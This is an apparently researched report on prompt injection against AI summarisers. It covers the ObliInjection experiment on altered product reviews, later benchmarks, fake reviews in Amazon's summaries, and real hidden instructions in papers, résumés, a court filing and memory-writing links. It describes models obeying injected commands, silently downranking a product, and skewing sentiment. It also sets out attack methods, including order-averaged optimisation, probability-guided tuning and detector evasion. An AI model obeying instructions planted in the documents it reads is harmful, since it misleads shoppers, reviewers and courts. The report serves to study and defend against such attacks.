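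An example with invented numbers shows the effect of averaging. Suppose one altered review produces the attacker's sentence 98% of the time when it comes last but only 1% of the time when it is in the middle. Its losses are 0.02 and 4.6, which average 2.3. Another review produces the sentence 70% of the time in either place, so its average loss is about 0.36. An attacker who tested only the last position would choose the first review, but the second has a lower average loss and is the better choice for someone who can't control the order.

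The attack worked even though the stand-in reviews differed clearly from the real ones in length and meaning, and the attacker used far fewer of them at a time than the hundred real reviews in the test.

### Results on open models

Wang and colleagues used 100 genuine reviews for each of 100 Amazon products. They tested seven open models, most of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they prepared one altered review to work on ten products at once. They shuffled it into each product's real reviews 50 times and counted how often the summary contained the word "useless".

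The table compares ObliInjection with three older attacks. The first is a hand-written injection that combines several known tricks. The second, Neural Exec, optimises a string for RAG systems but assumes that the texts appear in one fixed order. The third, JudgeDeceiver, was designed for models that pick the best of several answers. It varies the position of its own text but keeps the other texts in the same order.

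| Attack | Reviews: average | Reviews: lowest and highest model | News: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written injection | 5.9% | 0.0–16.4% | 22.2% |
| Neural Exec | 7.1% | 0.0–41.2% | 36.5% |
| JudgeDeceiver | 56.8% | 0.2–99.2% | 40.1% |
| ObliInjection | 99.0% | 98.0–99.8% | 98.7% |

In the news test, the model summarised six articles about one event, and the attacker wanted it to call the news fake. The hand-written injection worked better than in the review test, perhaps because there were only five other articles. On one model, Qwen3-4B, it succeeded 87.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also ran a question-answering test with ten passages, in which ObliInjection made the models reply that the answer was unknown in 99.6% of trials.

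The older attacks were tested outside the settings they were designed for, so their low success rates are weak evidence of how well they work elsewhere. The result for the hand-written injection also depends on how it was written, and later work suggests that a person can write a much more effective one.

An attacker could post the same altered review under many products instead of preparing a new one for each. When the team added their altered reviews to those of the 90 products they had not used in preparation, the attack succeeded 97.1% of the time on average, with a low of 89.8% on Llama-3-8B. For news events, the average was 97.6%. Preparing one text took less than four hours on a single data-centre graphics processor for six of the models, and about 13 hours on two processors for the largest. However, the high averages come from only a few texts, because all 500 summaries behind each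 model's main figure for reviews were generated from sets of reviews that included the same altered one.

### How much document order matters

Averaging over review orders accounts for only a modest part of ObliInjection's success, although the method is named for being oblivious to order. A version prepared with the stand-in reviews in one fixed order still succeeded with 90.8% of the review summaries. Another version averaged over random orders but used an older search program, and it succeeded with only 28.0%. The improved search therefore contributed more than the averaging. An injected text that worked in one order usually worked in others.

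The averaging made the attack more dependable, though, raising success on Mistral-7B from 64.2% to 99.2% for reviews and on Qwen-2.5-7B from 40.4% to 99.6% for news. An attacker who doesn't know which model the shop uses would have good reason to include the averaging.

Order also affects summaries that nobody has attacked, but much less. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised 40 sets of three news articles on abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. The model received each set in all six possible orders and was asked for a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, while the second and third positions did not differ from each other. Position explained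 roughly 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable effect. A shop that always put the newest review first might give it slightly too much weight, but far less than an altered review can gain.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of documents. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer to a question, and varied that document's position. On English questions, accuracy varied with position by 6.8 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and by 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering showed almost none of this bias. The questions had short answers, so results may differ for summaries. If the finding carries over to injected text, the position of an attacker's review would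 matter less, but a newer model may also be more likely to ignore an instruction in a review wherever it appears.

### Closed models

Most of the search requires white-box access, which attackers do not have to commercial models such as GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues therefore used open models to prepare the altered reviews, then tested them on closed models.

Texts prepared on one to four open models succeeded on GPT-4o in at most 3.0% of trials. The rate was zero with four models and 24.0% with five, so success on a closed model may depend a good deal on the particular text the search happens to find.

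The paper also gives a rate of 95.2% for GPT-4o, but achieving it required much more access. OpenAI's programming interface could return the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step of a reply. The team used these to calculate how close each candidate text came to producing the attacker's sentence, and still used open models for the rest. This took about 120,000 queries.

A customer who sees only a finished summary on a product page could not test candidate reviews this way. But a shop may well use a model that anyone can pay to query, and an attacker who knows or guesses which one can test candidates on it without touching the shop's system. The model's developer could make this harder by withholding the probabilities or by watching for very large numbers of similar queries.

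Withholding a model's probabilities protects it less if attackers can tune their texts on another model. The texts tuned with GPT-4o's probabilities succeeded on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 87.3% of trials, without tuning on any Gemini model. This is the most troubling result on closed models, but it comes from only one pair of models, and both are now well behind the best available.

### What counted as success

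Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their keyword test could count a fair summary as a successful attack, so they checked the outputs by hand. Of the review summaries that contained "useless", 93.1% were exactly the attacker's sentence, and the rest differed from it only in trivial formatting. They found no case of the word being used with the opposite meaning, so the keyword test does not explain the high success rates.

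The same check shows that the attack is crude. The model stopped summarising and printed one sentence, rather than writing a summary with a harsher tone. A shopper who saw it under a product with hundreds of good ratings would probably suspect an error, and a shop could catch it with a program that rejects very short summaries.

Praise worked almost as well as criticism. The average success rate was 97.7% when the goal was "The product is amazing!" and 98.8% when the goal was a summary calling the product average. A seller has an obvious motive for the first, and a rival has one for the second. A single sentence of mild disappointment would attract less suspicion than one calling the product useless, though it would still lack everything else a summary normally contains.

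The researchers did not test whether the attack could produce a full summary that reads normally but is slanted. A longer text is harder to force word for word. If a model wrote each token of the attacker's text with a probability of 99%, a five-token sentence would come out intact 95% of the time, but an 80-token summary only 45% of the time. An attacker could avoid this problem by asking for a critical summary and leaving the wording to the model. Some evidence suggests this might work. The team also got the seven open models to carry out unrelated tasks, such as deciding whether a message was spam, with average success rates of 94% to 98%. But each of those tasks had one fixed answer that the team could optimise for, while a slanted summary could be worded in many ways.

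An attack that misses its goal can still do damage. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, measured how often attacks succeeded and how well the agents still did their original tasks. Only 8.4% of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded, but its score on the original tasks fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack. ObliInjection's measure would not record this kind of damage to a review summary.

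The altered reviews would also have to reach the model. They contain meaningless strings that a person would notice at once. Wang and colleagues did not post any on a public site, so they did not test whether a shop would publish them. A shop may also summarise only some of its reviews, or do so in several stages, but the team assumed that the model reads the altered one. Software screening may not stop such reviews, because the team adapted them so that two detectors missed most of them. The researchers notified Amazon, Google and the developers of the models they had tested, and were still awaiting replies when they published the paper.

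### Later models

No one appears to have published a repeat of ObliInjection on models released in 2026. The closest follow-up is *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of ObliInjection's three authors. It tested injections in long documents, with goals that a real attacker might have. In one of its four tasks, a model summarised a long email thread and drafted a reply, and the attacker wanted the summary to include a chosen link. This change is subtler than ObliInjection's because the rest of the summary can remain intact.

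The attacks that worked best on emails in this test needed no optimised string, only a message claiming to come from an IT administrator, much as Eve claimed that her sales report took precedence over all others. On five small open models, these messages got the link into 70% to 83% of summaries, compared with 20% to 48% for other hand-written injections. Liu and colleagues also found that injections worked at the beginning, middle or end of a document. The 5.9% for hand-written text in the ObliInjection experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a person with some skill can achieve, at least against small models.

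Comparisons between older and newer models give mixed results. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on documents that models use to write compliance paperwork. It included three model families from the ObliInjection experiment at similar sizes, and attacks on them had average success rates of 84% to 90%. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Attacks that tried to override the task, the kind ObliInjection most resembles, never succeeded on Claude. But attacks meant to falsify the content succeeded in every trial with GPT-4o, so a model that often keeps to its task can still be easy to mislead about the facts.

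A shop can't assume that its summaries are safe just because it has switched to a newer model. In the tests for *INFUSE*, 26.3% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5, compared with 8.4% against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The rate was highest for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 41.9%, and was 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These agents were carrying out tasks, not summarising reviews, and the attacks were not optimised for each model as ObliInjection's texts were.

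### Subtler slants

A slanted summary would be more useful to a seller or a rival than a single crude sentence, because readers would have no reason to distrust it. It could also affect sales. In a study at the University of California San Diego, people said they would buy a product 52.3% of the time after reading the original reviews and 83.7% of the time after reading positive summaries by language models, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The models had made the reviews sound more positive without any attacker's involvement. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, or a relative increase of 60%. Participants only said what they would buy, so the effect on real purchases may be smaller.

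It is less certain whether one document can create such a slant. Experiments on academic peer review offer fairly close evidence, because a review of a paper is partly a summary of its strengths and weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that instructions inserted into papers raised several models' scores and softened their criticisms. The GPT-5 family was much more resistant. In a closer analysis of Gemini 3 Flash, the wording of the instruction mattered most, followed by its location in the paper. But the attacker in these experiments writes the entire document under review, whereas a fake product review is only one of many texts being summarized.

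Attackers seem to need more documents when those documents are truthful but one-sided. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added such documents to a collection on 210 controversial questions. When the added documents were an average of 18.9% of those on a topic, the answers of all four models shifted towards the attacker's side, and the shift grew as the share increased. In a set of a hundred reviews, that share would be about 19 fake reviews.

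A text can sometimes get into an AI answer without containing any command. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes a program that learned to rewrite search snippets in a style that a model was more likely to cite. One rewritten snippet recommended watch straps for tying people up, and the model cited the search result that contained it. Another attempt failed, apparently because the search result's title also affected the model's choice. Two examples can't show how often such rewrites would work, but they suggest that style may partly determine what a model includes.

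The most detailed test of a single altered document on models from 2026 is *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026), which concerns product recommendations. Paeng gave models 40 documents about wireless earbuds and asked for a ranking. Four were about a little-known brand, and Paeng changed one of those. One version of it contained an instruction disguised as metadata, and another contained only persuasive writing, such as emotional praise, signs of being up to date and a false claim to be ranked first. The table shows how often the brand's product ranked in the top two.

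| Model | Unchanged | Hidden instruction | Persuasive writing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 12% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 8% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 8% | 66% |

The hidden instruction helped the brand on GPT-4o-mini and worked in the same direction on three models of the GPT-5 family, but it backfired on the two larger Claude models. When Paeng combined it with the persuasive writing and a longer text, Opus never put the product in its top two in 50 trials. Without the altered document, Opus put the product there 28% of the time. The instruction therefore seems to have also lowered the weight Opus gave to the brand's three honest documents. Opus ranked other brands higher without refusing the request or warning the user.

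Paeng attributes this to safety training, which may lead the Claude models to treat anything connected with an injection as unsafe. The experiment doesn't establish the cause, because the two model families differ in many ways. It also covers only one kind of product, and each figure for the larger Claude models comes from 50 trials. If the effect is real, a company could plant a clumsy instruction praising a rival's product in the hope that the model would mark the rival down. Product reviews would be an easy place to try this, since buyers can post under products they want to harm. But a summary of one product's reviews can't switch to another brand, so it is unclear what form the penalty would take.

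The last column of the table matters most to a seller who wants a better summary. Persuasive writing with no hidden instruction raised the product's share from 26% to 70% on Sonnet and from 14% to 37% on Haiku. The smaller gains on GPT-4o-mini and Opus could be due to chance. On the Claude models, ordinary-looking praise worked better than a hidden command, and it is much harder to tell apart from an honest review.

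## Ordinary fake reviews in Amazon's AI summaries

The altered reviews from Wang's group never appeared in a shop, but ordinary fake reviews do appear on Amazon, which has used AI to summarise its customers' reviews since August 2023. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* that these summaries give fake reviews more weight than genuine ones. Their evidence concerns many reviews rather than a single one, and those reviews only need to sound alike; they don't have to contain an instruction or a strange string.

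### How Amazon makes its summaries

Amazon shows a short paragraph above the reviews, along with up to eight keywords, each marked positive, neutral or negative. An early example in Marketplace's *Can AI product review summaries help us make better purchase decisions?* (2023) said that customers liked an ant bait's appearance and performance, but that some complained about its stickiness.

Vaughn Schermerhorn, Amazon's director of community shopping, said the company wanted to make common themes easier to understand. Zhai and Ching reconstruct how the summaries are produced from a document by Amazon's engineers. Conventional machine-learning software extracts the keywords that reviews mention most often. It then classifies the tone of the reviews that mention each keyword and combines the results into one overall assessment per keyword. Finally, a small language model writes the summary paragraph.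 A review that mentions none of the keywords does not affect these assessments, although it counts as much as any other towards the average star rating. Amazon shows a summary only when a product's reviews have enough mentions in common, as they did for 14,479 of the 16,851 products that Zhai and Ching collected.

This differs from the ObliInjection experiment, in which one model read all hundred reviews at once. If Amazon's small model receives only the keywords and verdicts, an instruction hidden in a review would not reach it. But the engineers' document covers only the basic features, so the model may also receive excerpts from reviews.

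### Do fake reviews count for more?

Sellers who buy reviews recruit people on Facebook, Telegram and similar services, and refund the price of the product in return for five stars. Someone who hardly knows a product tends to praise its general merits, while a genuine buyer is more likely to describe a particular experience. Zhai and Ching therefore expect fake reviews to mention common themes more often. They say that a summary overrepresents fake reviews if

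E[W | fake] > E[W | genuine]

where W is the number of extracted keywords that a review mentions and E is the average.

Nobody outside Amazon can see which reviews its software used, or know for certain which are fake, so Zhai and Ching rely on three proxies. The most direct uses an archive of older reviews. Earlier studies had identified sellers who probably bought reviews and accounts that probably posted them. The researchers classify a review as fake if it gives five stars, is for a product from one of those sellers and comes from one of those accounts.

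| Average per review | Fake | All genuine | Genuine, five stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 58 | 46 | 43 |
| Similarity to others in its group | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Amazon keywords mentioned | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and two other ways of extracting keywords gave the same pattern. Some of the "genuine" reviews may be fakes that the earlier studies missed, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

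Length explains a good part of the result, though. The fake reviews mentioned 55% more keywords than genuine five-star reviews, but they were also 33% longer, so they mentioned only about 17% more per word. A long, honest review would gain some of the same advantage.

The other two proxies apply to whole products. Amazon rarely buys fake reviews for the goods it sells itself, so these products should have fewer of them. RateBud, a commercial website, grades the credibility of a product's reviews, and Zhai and Ching treat grades of C and below as a sign of more fakes. For each product, they divided the total mentions of all keywords by the number of reviews. This ratio was 0.33 for products sold by Amazon and 0.45 for the rest, and 0.75 for products with low RateBud grades and 0.40 for the others.

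To conclude from this that fake reviews mention more keywords, the researchers assume that the average for fake reviews is the same across products, and likewise for genuine ones. In that case,

difference between two groups of products = (difference in their share of fakes) × (extra keywords per fake review)

In the archive, a fake review mentioned about 0.19 more keywords than a genuine one. For this difference alone to produce the gap of 0.35 between RateBud's groups, their shares of fake reviews would have to differ by 185 percentage points, which is impossible. The calculation is rough, because the researchers did their own keyword matching for the archived reviews but used Amazon's counts for whole products. Still, it suggests that the two groups also differ in other ways.

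RateBud's grades have further problems as a proxy. About 70% of the products in the low group have a C, which RateBud defines as "good". The grades also depend partly on the text of the reviews, so if RateBud marks down reviews that sound alike, products with low grades would share more keywords whether or not anyone had paid for the reviews.

Zhai and Ching have better support for the comparison with Amazon's own products. Sellers usually refund the purchase price to fake reviewers, so fake reviews cost more for expensive products and should be rarer there. The gap between Amazon's products and the rest largely disappeared among expensive products, which fits their explanation, although expensive products also differ from cheap ones in other ways.

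### More favourable summaries and better sales

The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 to estimate from each summary paragraph, from one to five, how good consumers thought the product was. They compared products on the same page of search results and adjusted for star ratings. Paragraphs about products with low RateBud grades scored 0.11 points higher than others, and those about products sold by Amazon scored 0.08 points lower. A shopper would hardly notice such small differences in a single summary.

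The reported effect on sales is much larger. After Amazon introduced the summaries, the sales rank of products with low grades improved by about 20% relative to similar products, for example from 1,000th to 800th place. The rank of products sold by Amazon worsened by about 10%. The groups' trends had not differed significantly in the months before the launch.

This does not establish that the summaries caused the change. Amazon introduced them on 14 August 2023, and anything else that began to favour outside sellers at about that time would look the same in the data. The choice of products may also have affected the result. Zhai and Ching took products that appeared in search results in September 2025 and then looked back at their sales. A product whose sales took off in late 2023 would have been more likely to appear in those results. It would also probably have collected reviews quickly,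 which could have lowered its RateBud grade, because the grade takes into account how quickly reviews arrive.

A 20% improvement in rank also seems large for a tenth-of-a-point difference in tone. Shoppers may respond to the summary's prominent position or to particular keywords, but the study does not measure what they read.

### Two drafts of the same paper

The results above come from an April 2026 draft marked as preliminary. A January draft, *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026), reported nearly the same effects on sales rank from a slightly different set of products. The evidence from individual reviews changed much more. In January, the researchers grouped reviews by theme and found that 50% of fake reviews belonged to some group, compared with 42% of genuine ones. In April, they counted keywords instead and found almost twice as many in fake reviews as in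 genuine ones. Fake reviews have an advantage on both measures, but it looks much smaller on the January one.

The archive also changed between drafts. Under the same definition of a fake, the average share of fake reviews per product was 68% in the first draft and 18% in the second. The second draft covers 3,389 products instead of 15,041, with more reviews for each. The pattern held despite this large change, which is somewhat reassuring.

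The April draft also corrects the description of one measure, the number of mentions per review. The January draft described it as the percentage of reviews that the summary represents, but the measure counted a review twice if that review mentioned two keywords.

The January draft included a test that the April draft omits without explanation. The researchers subtracted each product's average star rating from the score of its summary paragraph. Among products not sold by Amazon, this difference was about 0.09 points higher for those with low RateBud grades. Because the test compared the summary directly with the rating, which gives every review equal weight, it came closer than the others to showing that summaries add a distortion of their own.

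### One review and a coordinated group

An example with invented numbers shows why a method that resists one reviewer can be vulnerable to ten. A product has 100 genuine reviews with an average of 3.5 stars. Of the 20 that mention the battery, eight (40%) praise it and 12 complain about it. The seller then buys five-star reviews that all praise the battery.

| Fake reviews added | Average rating | Positive comments on the battery |
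|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 40% |
| One | 3.51 | 43% |
| Ten | 3.64 | 60% |

A single fake review changes little, whether it is counted among all reviews or only those that mention the battery. Ten fakes make up 9% of all reviews but a third of those that mention the battery, and they change the summary of the battery from mostly negative to mostly positive. The method counts each comment on a theme equally, which limits the influence of any one reviewer. But it leaves out reviews that don't mention the theme, which gives more influence to a group whose members all say the same thing about it.

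If a model instead reads every review in one pass, a single review with an effective instruction can replace the whole summary. A group of slanted texts without an instruction may gain only about as much influence as its share of the material. Wu and Saxena saw this in their experiments, but nobody seems to have tested it with product reviews.

An attack that works with one review would also cost less. A hundred fake reviews of a $30 product cost the seller about $3,000 in refunds, while a single review costs one purchase, so a high price would no longer offer much protection. Someone who wants to harm a competitor could also afford the attack. Zhai and Ching note that negative fake reviews of rivals are rare on Amazon, partly because a seller has so many competitors and each review is expensive.

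Counting themes and averaging stars both assume that reviewers are independent, so neither solves the problem of coordinated reviews. A shop could count very similar reviews as one, but that would also merge genuine reviews when many buyers report the same obvious fault. It could instead remove fake reviews before summarising, and Amazon does remove many. By 2023, about 36% of the reviews that Zhai and Ching classify as fake had disappeared from the site. The researchers warn that extracting common themes more accurately would make the problem worse, because the software would more reliably find the themes that fake reviews share.

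### How summaries affect readers

A summary can mislead without any fake reviews. UC San Diego reports that language models changed the sentiment of the reviews they summarised in 26.5% of cases. The first version of the underlying research, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), gave a figure of 21.9% for four models. The team later submitted the work for peer review as *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) and added two newer models after a reviewer's question.

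The average over all six models is 26.4%, but half of the material was news interviews. For Amazon reviews alone, it is 22.4%. Each summary covered just one review, so these figures may not apply to a paragraph that summarizes hundreds of reviews.

GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of the Amazon reviews sound more favourable and 8.1% less favourable. The most common change in the four original models was from positive to neutral. Another language model assigned these sentiment labels, and a peer reviewer objected that a single label may oversimplify a review that contains both praise and criticism.

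In the San Diego experiment on readers, summaries raised stated purchases from 52.3% to 83.7%. The experiment had only 70 participants, and the researchers chose examples in which the summary drastically changed the tone. The result shows how strongly such a change can affect people, but it doesn't measure the effect of an average summary.

ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* adds that participants chose between two manufacturers of a household product, such as an electric kettle. The summary for one had become more positive, while the text for the other had kept its tone. If every choice worked this way, someone with no preference would pick each product half the time, so the 52.3% would be close to chance and the 83.7% would measure preference between two manufacturers rather than willingness to buy. The experiment was also added late. The version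 submitted for peer review declared no human participants, and the chair overseeing the review said the researchers had reported a pilot study on decisions in their reply to the reviews.

Choi, Ghose and colleagues found much smaller effects in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, a field experiment with real purchases on a large online car marketplace in Asia. They randomly assigned 152,634 users to see different review summaries or none. When a summary carried no label, leaving out the car's weaknesses raised the rate of requests for a dealer appointment from 2.51% to 2.70%. Purchases rose from 70 to 85, which could be due to chance. The cars cost about $62,000 on average, and their buyers probably look beyond a summary, so the effect could be larger for cheap goods.

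Criticism had more effect when users knew it came from an AI. A summary with both strengths and weaknesses led to 70 purchases without a label and 38 with the label "AI-Generated", even though the label increased requests for appointments. The researchers suggest that people assume the weaknesses in an AI summary are widespread problems. A fault invented by an attacker might therefore do more damage in an AI summary than in an ordinary review.

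### Positive bias without an attacker

Quan and Shen of Virginia Tech looked for a general bias towards praise by comparing AI summaries for 905 American hotels on TripAdvisor with 96,630 guest reviews. They presented the work, *Soft Deception by Design* (2026), to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They scored the texts with VADER, which rates sentiment from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels rated between about 2.5 and 3 stars, and was also larger for hotels with few reviews.

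The researchers suggest that language models have a tendency towards positive wording and fall back on it when the reviews offer little information. The way VADER works could explain part of the gap, however. It adds up the scores of the emotional words in a text and converts the total x into a final score of

x / √(x² + 15)

Suppose three reviews have totals of +4 and a fourth has −2. Their final scores are 0.72, 0.72, 0.72 and −0.46, which average 0.42. A summary that repeated every emotional word from all four would have a total of +10 and a score of 0.93, even though it left out no criticism. This effect would be strongest for hotels with mixed reviews, which is roughly where Quan and Shen found the largest gap.

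Quan and Shen's results therefore show that TripAdvisor's summaries score very high, but not how much criticism the summaries leave out. Measuring that would require comparing the complaints in the reviews with those in the summaries. They acknowledge that they studied only one platform and relied on VADER alone.

### The law on fake reviews

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. According to Choi and colleagues, it targets fake or false reviews, including deceptive practices that use AI. The UK Parliament also legislated against fake reviews in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Zhai and Ching discuss whether these laws cover text aimed at a summarising model.

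Whether a ban on fake reviews covers a review that contains instructions to an AI model probably depends on the rest of the review. If a seller pays someone to praise a product they have never used, the review is fake whether a person or a model reads it. The case is less clear when a genuine buyer gives an honest opinion and adds a line telling the model to call the product useless. That line is an instruction, not a false account of the buyer's experience, so the ban may not cover it.

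A broader rule against deception might cover manipulated summaries. Under the FTC's long-standing test, which Quan and Shen cite, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. A manipulated summary could mislead a shopper in this way even though the attacker wrote only for the model. It would still be unclear whether the attacker, the shop or both should be held responsible. Quan and Shen propose that the FTC also apply its deception standard to how AI summaries present reviews when nobody has tampered with them, but this is not the agency's policy.

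Any such law may also be harder to enforce against a single reviewer. A seller who buys reviews in bulk has to recruit and pay strangers, which leaves messages and refunds that investigators can trace. A rival who needs only one review can buy the product and write the review alone.

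## Hidden instructions found in real documents

The rival who plants one hostile review is still hypothetical, but people have hidden instructions to language models in other kinds of documents. A hidden instruction shows that someone hoped a model would read it, but only separate evidence can show that a model read and obeyed it, and that anyone's decision changed as a result. Most known cases lack that evidence.

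### Research papers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found hidden text in preprints (papers released before peer review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. The text contained instructions to praise the paper, in case a reviewer had a chatbot do the review. Superinteressante's *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações* traces the practice to a November 2024 social media post by an Nvidia researcher, who suggested that such text might help authors avoid harsh AI reviews. One group of authors hid 186 words of "review requirements" in the space after a full stop.

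Zhicheng Lin identified 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions in a commentary that Search Engine Journal describes. At least one author claimed the instructions were a trap for reviewers who secretly used a model. Lin didn't believe it, because someone setting a trap would tell the model not to review the paper, whereas these instructions were to give a good review.

Similar text has since turned up in a published paper. In November 2026, Taylor & Francis retracted an article from a biomechanics journal after readers noticed instructions in its data availability statement. According to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation*, the authors confirmed adding a hidden prompt to the revised manuscript. The prompt therefore can't have influenced reviews of the first version. The retraction notice treats the prompt itself as the breach of policy and mentions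 no effect on the reviews.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) also describes a preprint with an instruction in one of its figures, in tiny type the same colour as the graph. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University, found it by searching the file for the word "Ignore". The journal version doesn't contain the instruction.

The best evidence that hidden instructions work in everyday use comes from conference organisers, who put them into papers to catch reviewers misusing language models. Nihar Shah's team did this with every submission to ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and identified hundreds of such reviewers, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026). Another conference, NeurIPS, hid text telling models to include certain stock phrases in their reviews. Nobody knows how many AI-written reviews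 went undetected, and adding a stock phrase changes a review much less than changing its verdict. The hidden text also misled Sören Auer, a NeurIPS reviewer, who at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction.

A history professor at Alcorn State University set a similar trap by hiding a request to mention Madagascar in an assignment on the industrial revolution. Madagascar appeared in 32 of 35 students' answers, according to Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026). This was not a controlled experiment, and the students may have used different models.

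Federico Torrielli and colleagues at the University of Turin tested whether hidden text can change the verdict too. They put 100 real papers through ChatGPT and Gemini, and Search Engine Journal reports that instructions to review a paper favourably succeeded more than 98% of the time on both. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* would suggest a lower rate, since it found the GPT-5 family fairly resistant. The wording or the model versions may explain the difference. Authors who hid instructions in 2025 could well have gained from them if their reviewers used a chatbot, but no one has shown that a particular paper was accepted for this reason.

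### Résumés

The claim that about 1% of résumés contain hidden prompts comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés in two datasets from the recruitment company hireEZ. The detector looks for text that a person could not see, such as white or one-point type, and then uses a language model to classify whether that text was an attempt to manipulate the screening. It flagged 2,030 résumés in total, or 1.19% of one dataset and 0.91% of the other.

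More than 90% of those résumés contain hidden lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, but no instruction. Search Engine Journal is therefore wrong to say in a heading that 1% of résumés now carry hidden instructions. Only about 139 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained a command to a model, going by the shares in the two datasets.

Applicants were hiding keywords in 2019, before employers commonly used language models for screening. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in each half-year through 2023. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 but had fallen to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. The abstract mentions only the rise. Commands appeared in 9.5% of flagged résumés in the newer dataset, compared with 4.3% in the older one, so the use of hidden commands may be growing.

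Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, but their own checks leave it uncertain in both directions. They ran two detectors on 62,029 résumés, and the main one flagged 793. Manual checks of a sample suggest that about 683 of those were real, and the second detector found another 41, for a total of about 724, which is fewer than the main detector flagged. They also checked 100 of the 61,151 résumés that both detectors had passed and found no missed cases, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3%, or more than 1,800 undetected cases.

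Real applicants hid text written in ordinary words, most often a plain list of skills. None of the hidden texts was a machine-optimised string like the ones Wang's group put into reviews.

The researchers had no data on hiring decisions and chose not to test the attacks on live systems, so the study can't show whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending résumé screening, cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. At a rate of 1%, an applicant who hides such text would usually be the only one doing so in a small pool, which is the more favourable case.

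### A court filing in Connecticut

On 24 July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion with instructions in three-point white type for any AI model reading it. The instructions were to agree with the motion and work towards reversing a clerk's earlier decision against him. Judge Walter Spader Jr. noticed unusual white space while reading the case file on paper, according to *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026).

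Spader warned Elliott about concealed text and called a hearing. Elliott then hid more messages, including a greeting on the morning of the hearing. He said the original instructions were meant to check whether the court was using AI and the later messages were a joke. Spader didn't find this credible.

The attempt did not affect any ruling because the court does not use AI to review filings. Spader still imposed a sanction on 6 August, reasoning that "the wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). Elliott must now file on paper, which also prevents the trick from working because a scanner cannot pick up white text from a printed page. Bush and Gray think this is the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. Masnick and Moody's collected Techdirt posts, *prompt injection*, mention an earlier case in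 a Brazilian labour court that ended in a fine.

Connecticut's new court rule on AI requires people to check what a model produces. Spader pointed out that it doesn't cover tampering with what a model reads, so he relied on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings. He also warned that any document a lawyer receives from an opponent could carry such an instruction, though he didn't say this had happened. That situation is closer to a company's knowledge base than Elliott's motion was, because a legal team may use an assistant to search thousands of an opponent's files.

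### Links that write to an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) described companies that use "Summarize with AI" buttons to promote themselves. The button is a link that opens an assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary of the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. An assistant's memory carries a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. If the assistant saves the instruction there, its answers may favour the company weeks later.

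Unlike in the other cases, the page being summarised need not contain an injected instruction. The instruction is in the link and reaches the model as though the user had typed it, so a model that perfectly separated instructions from documents might still follow it.

Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries in 60 days of links from email traffic. The sample is weak evidence of how common the buttons are on the web. One of the companies was a security provider, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*. Free tools generate the links, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get cited more often in AI answers.

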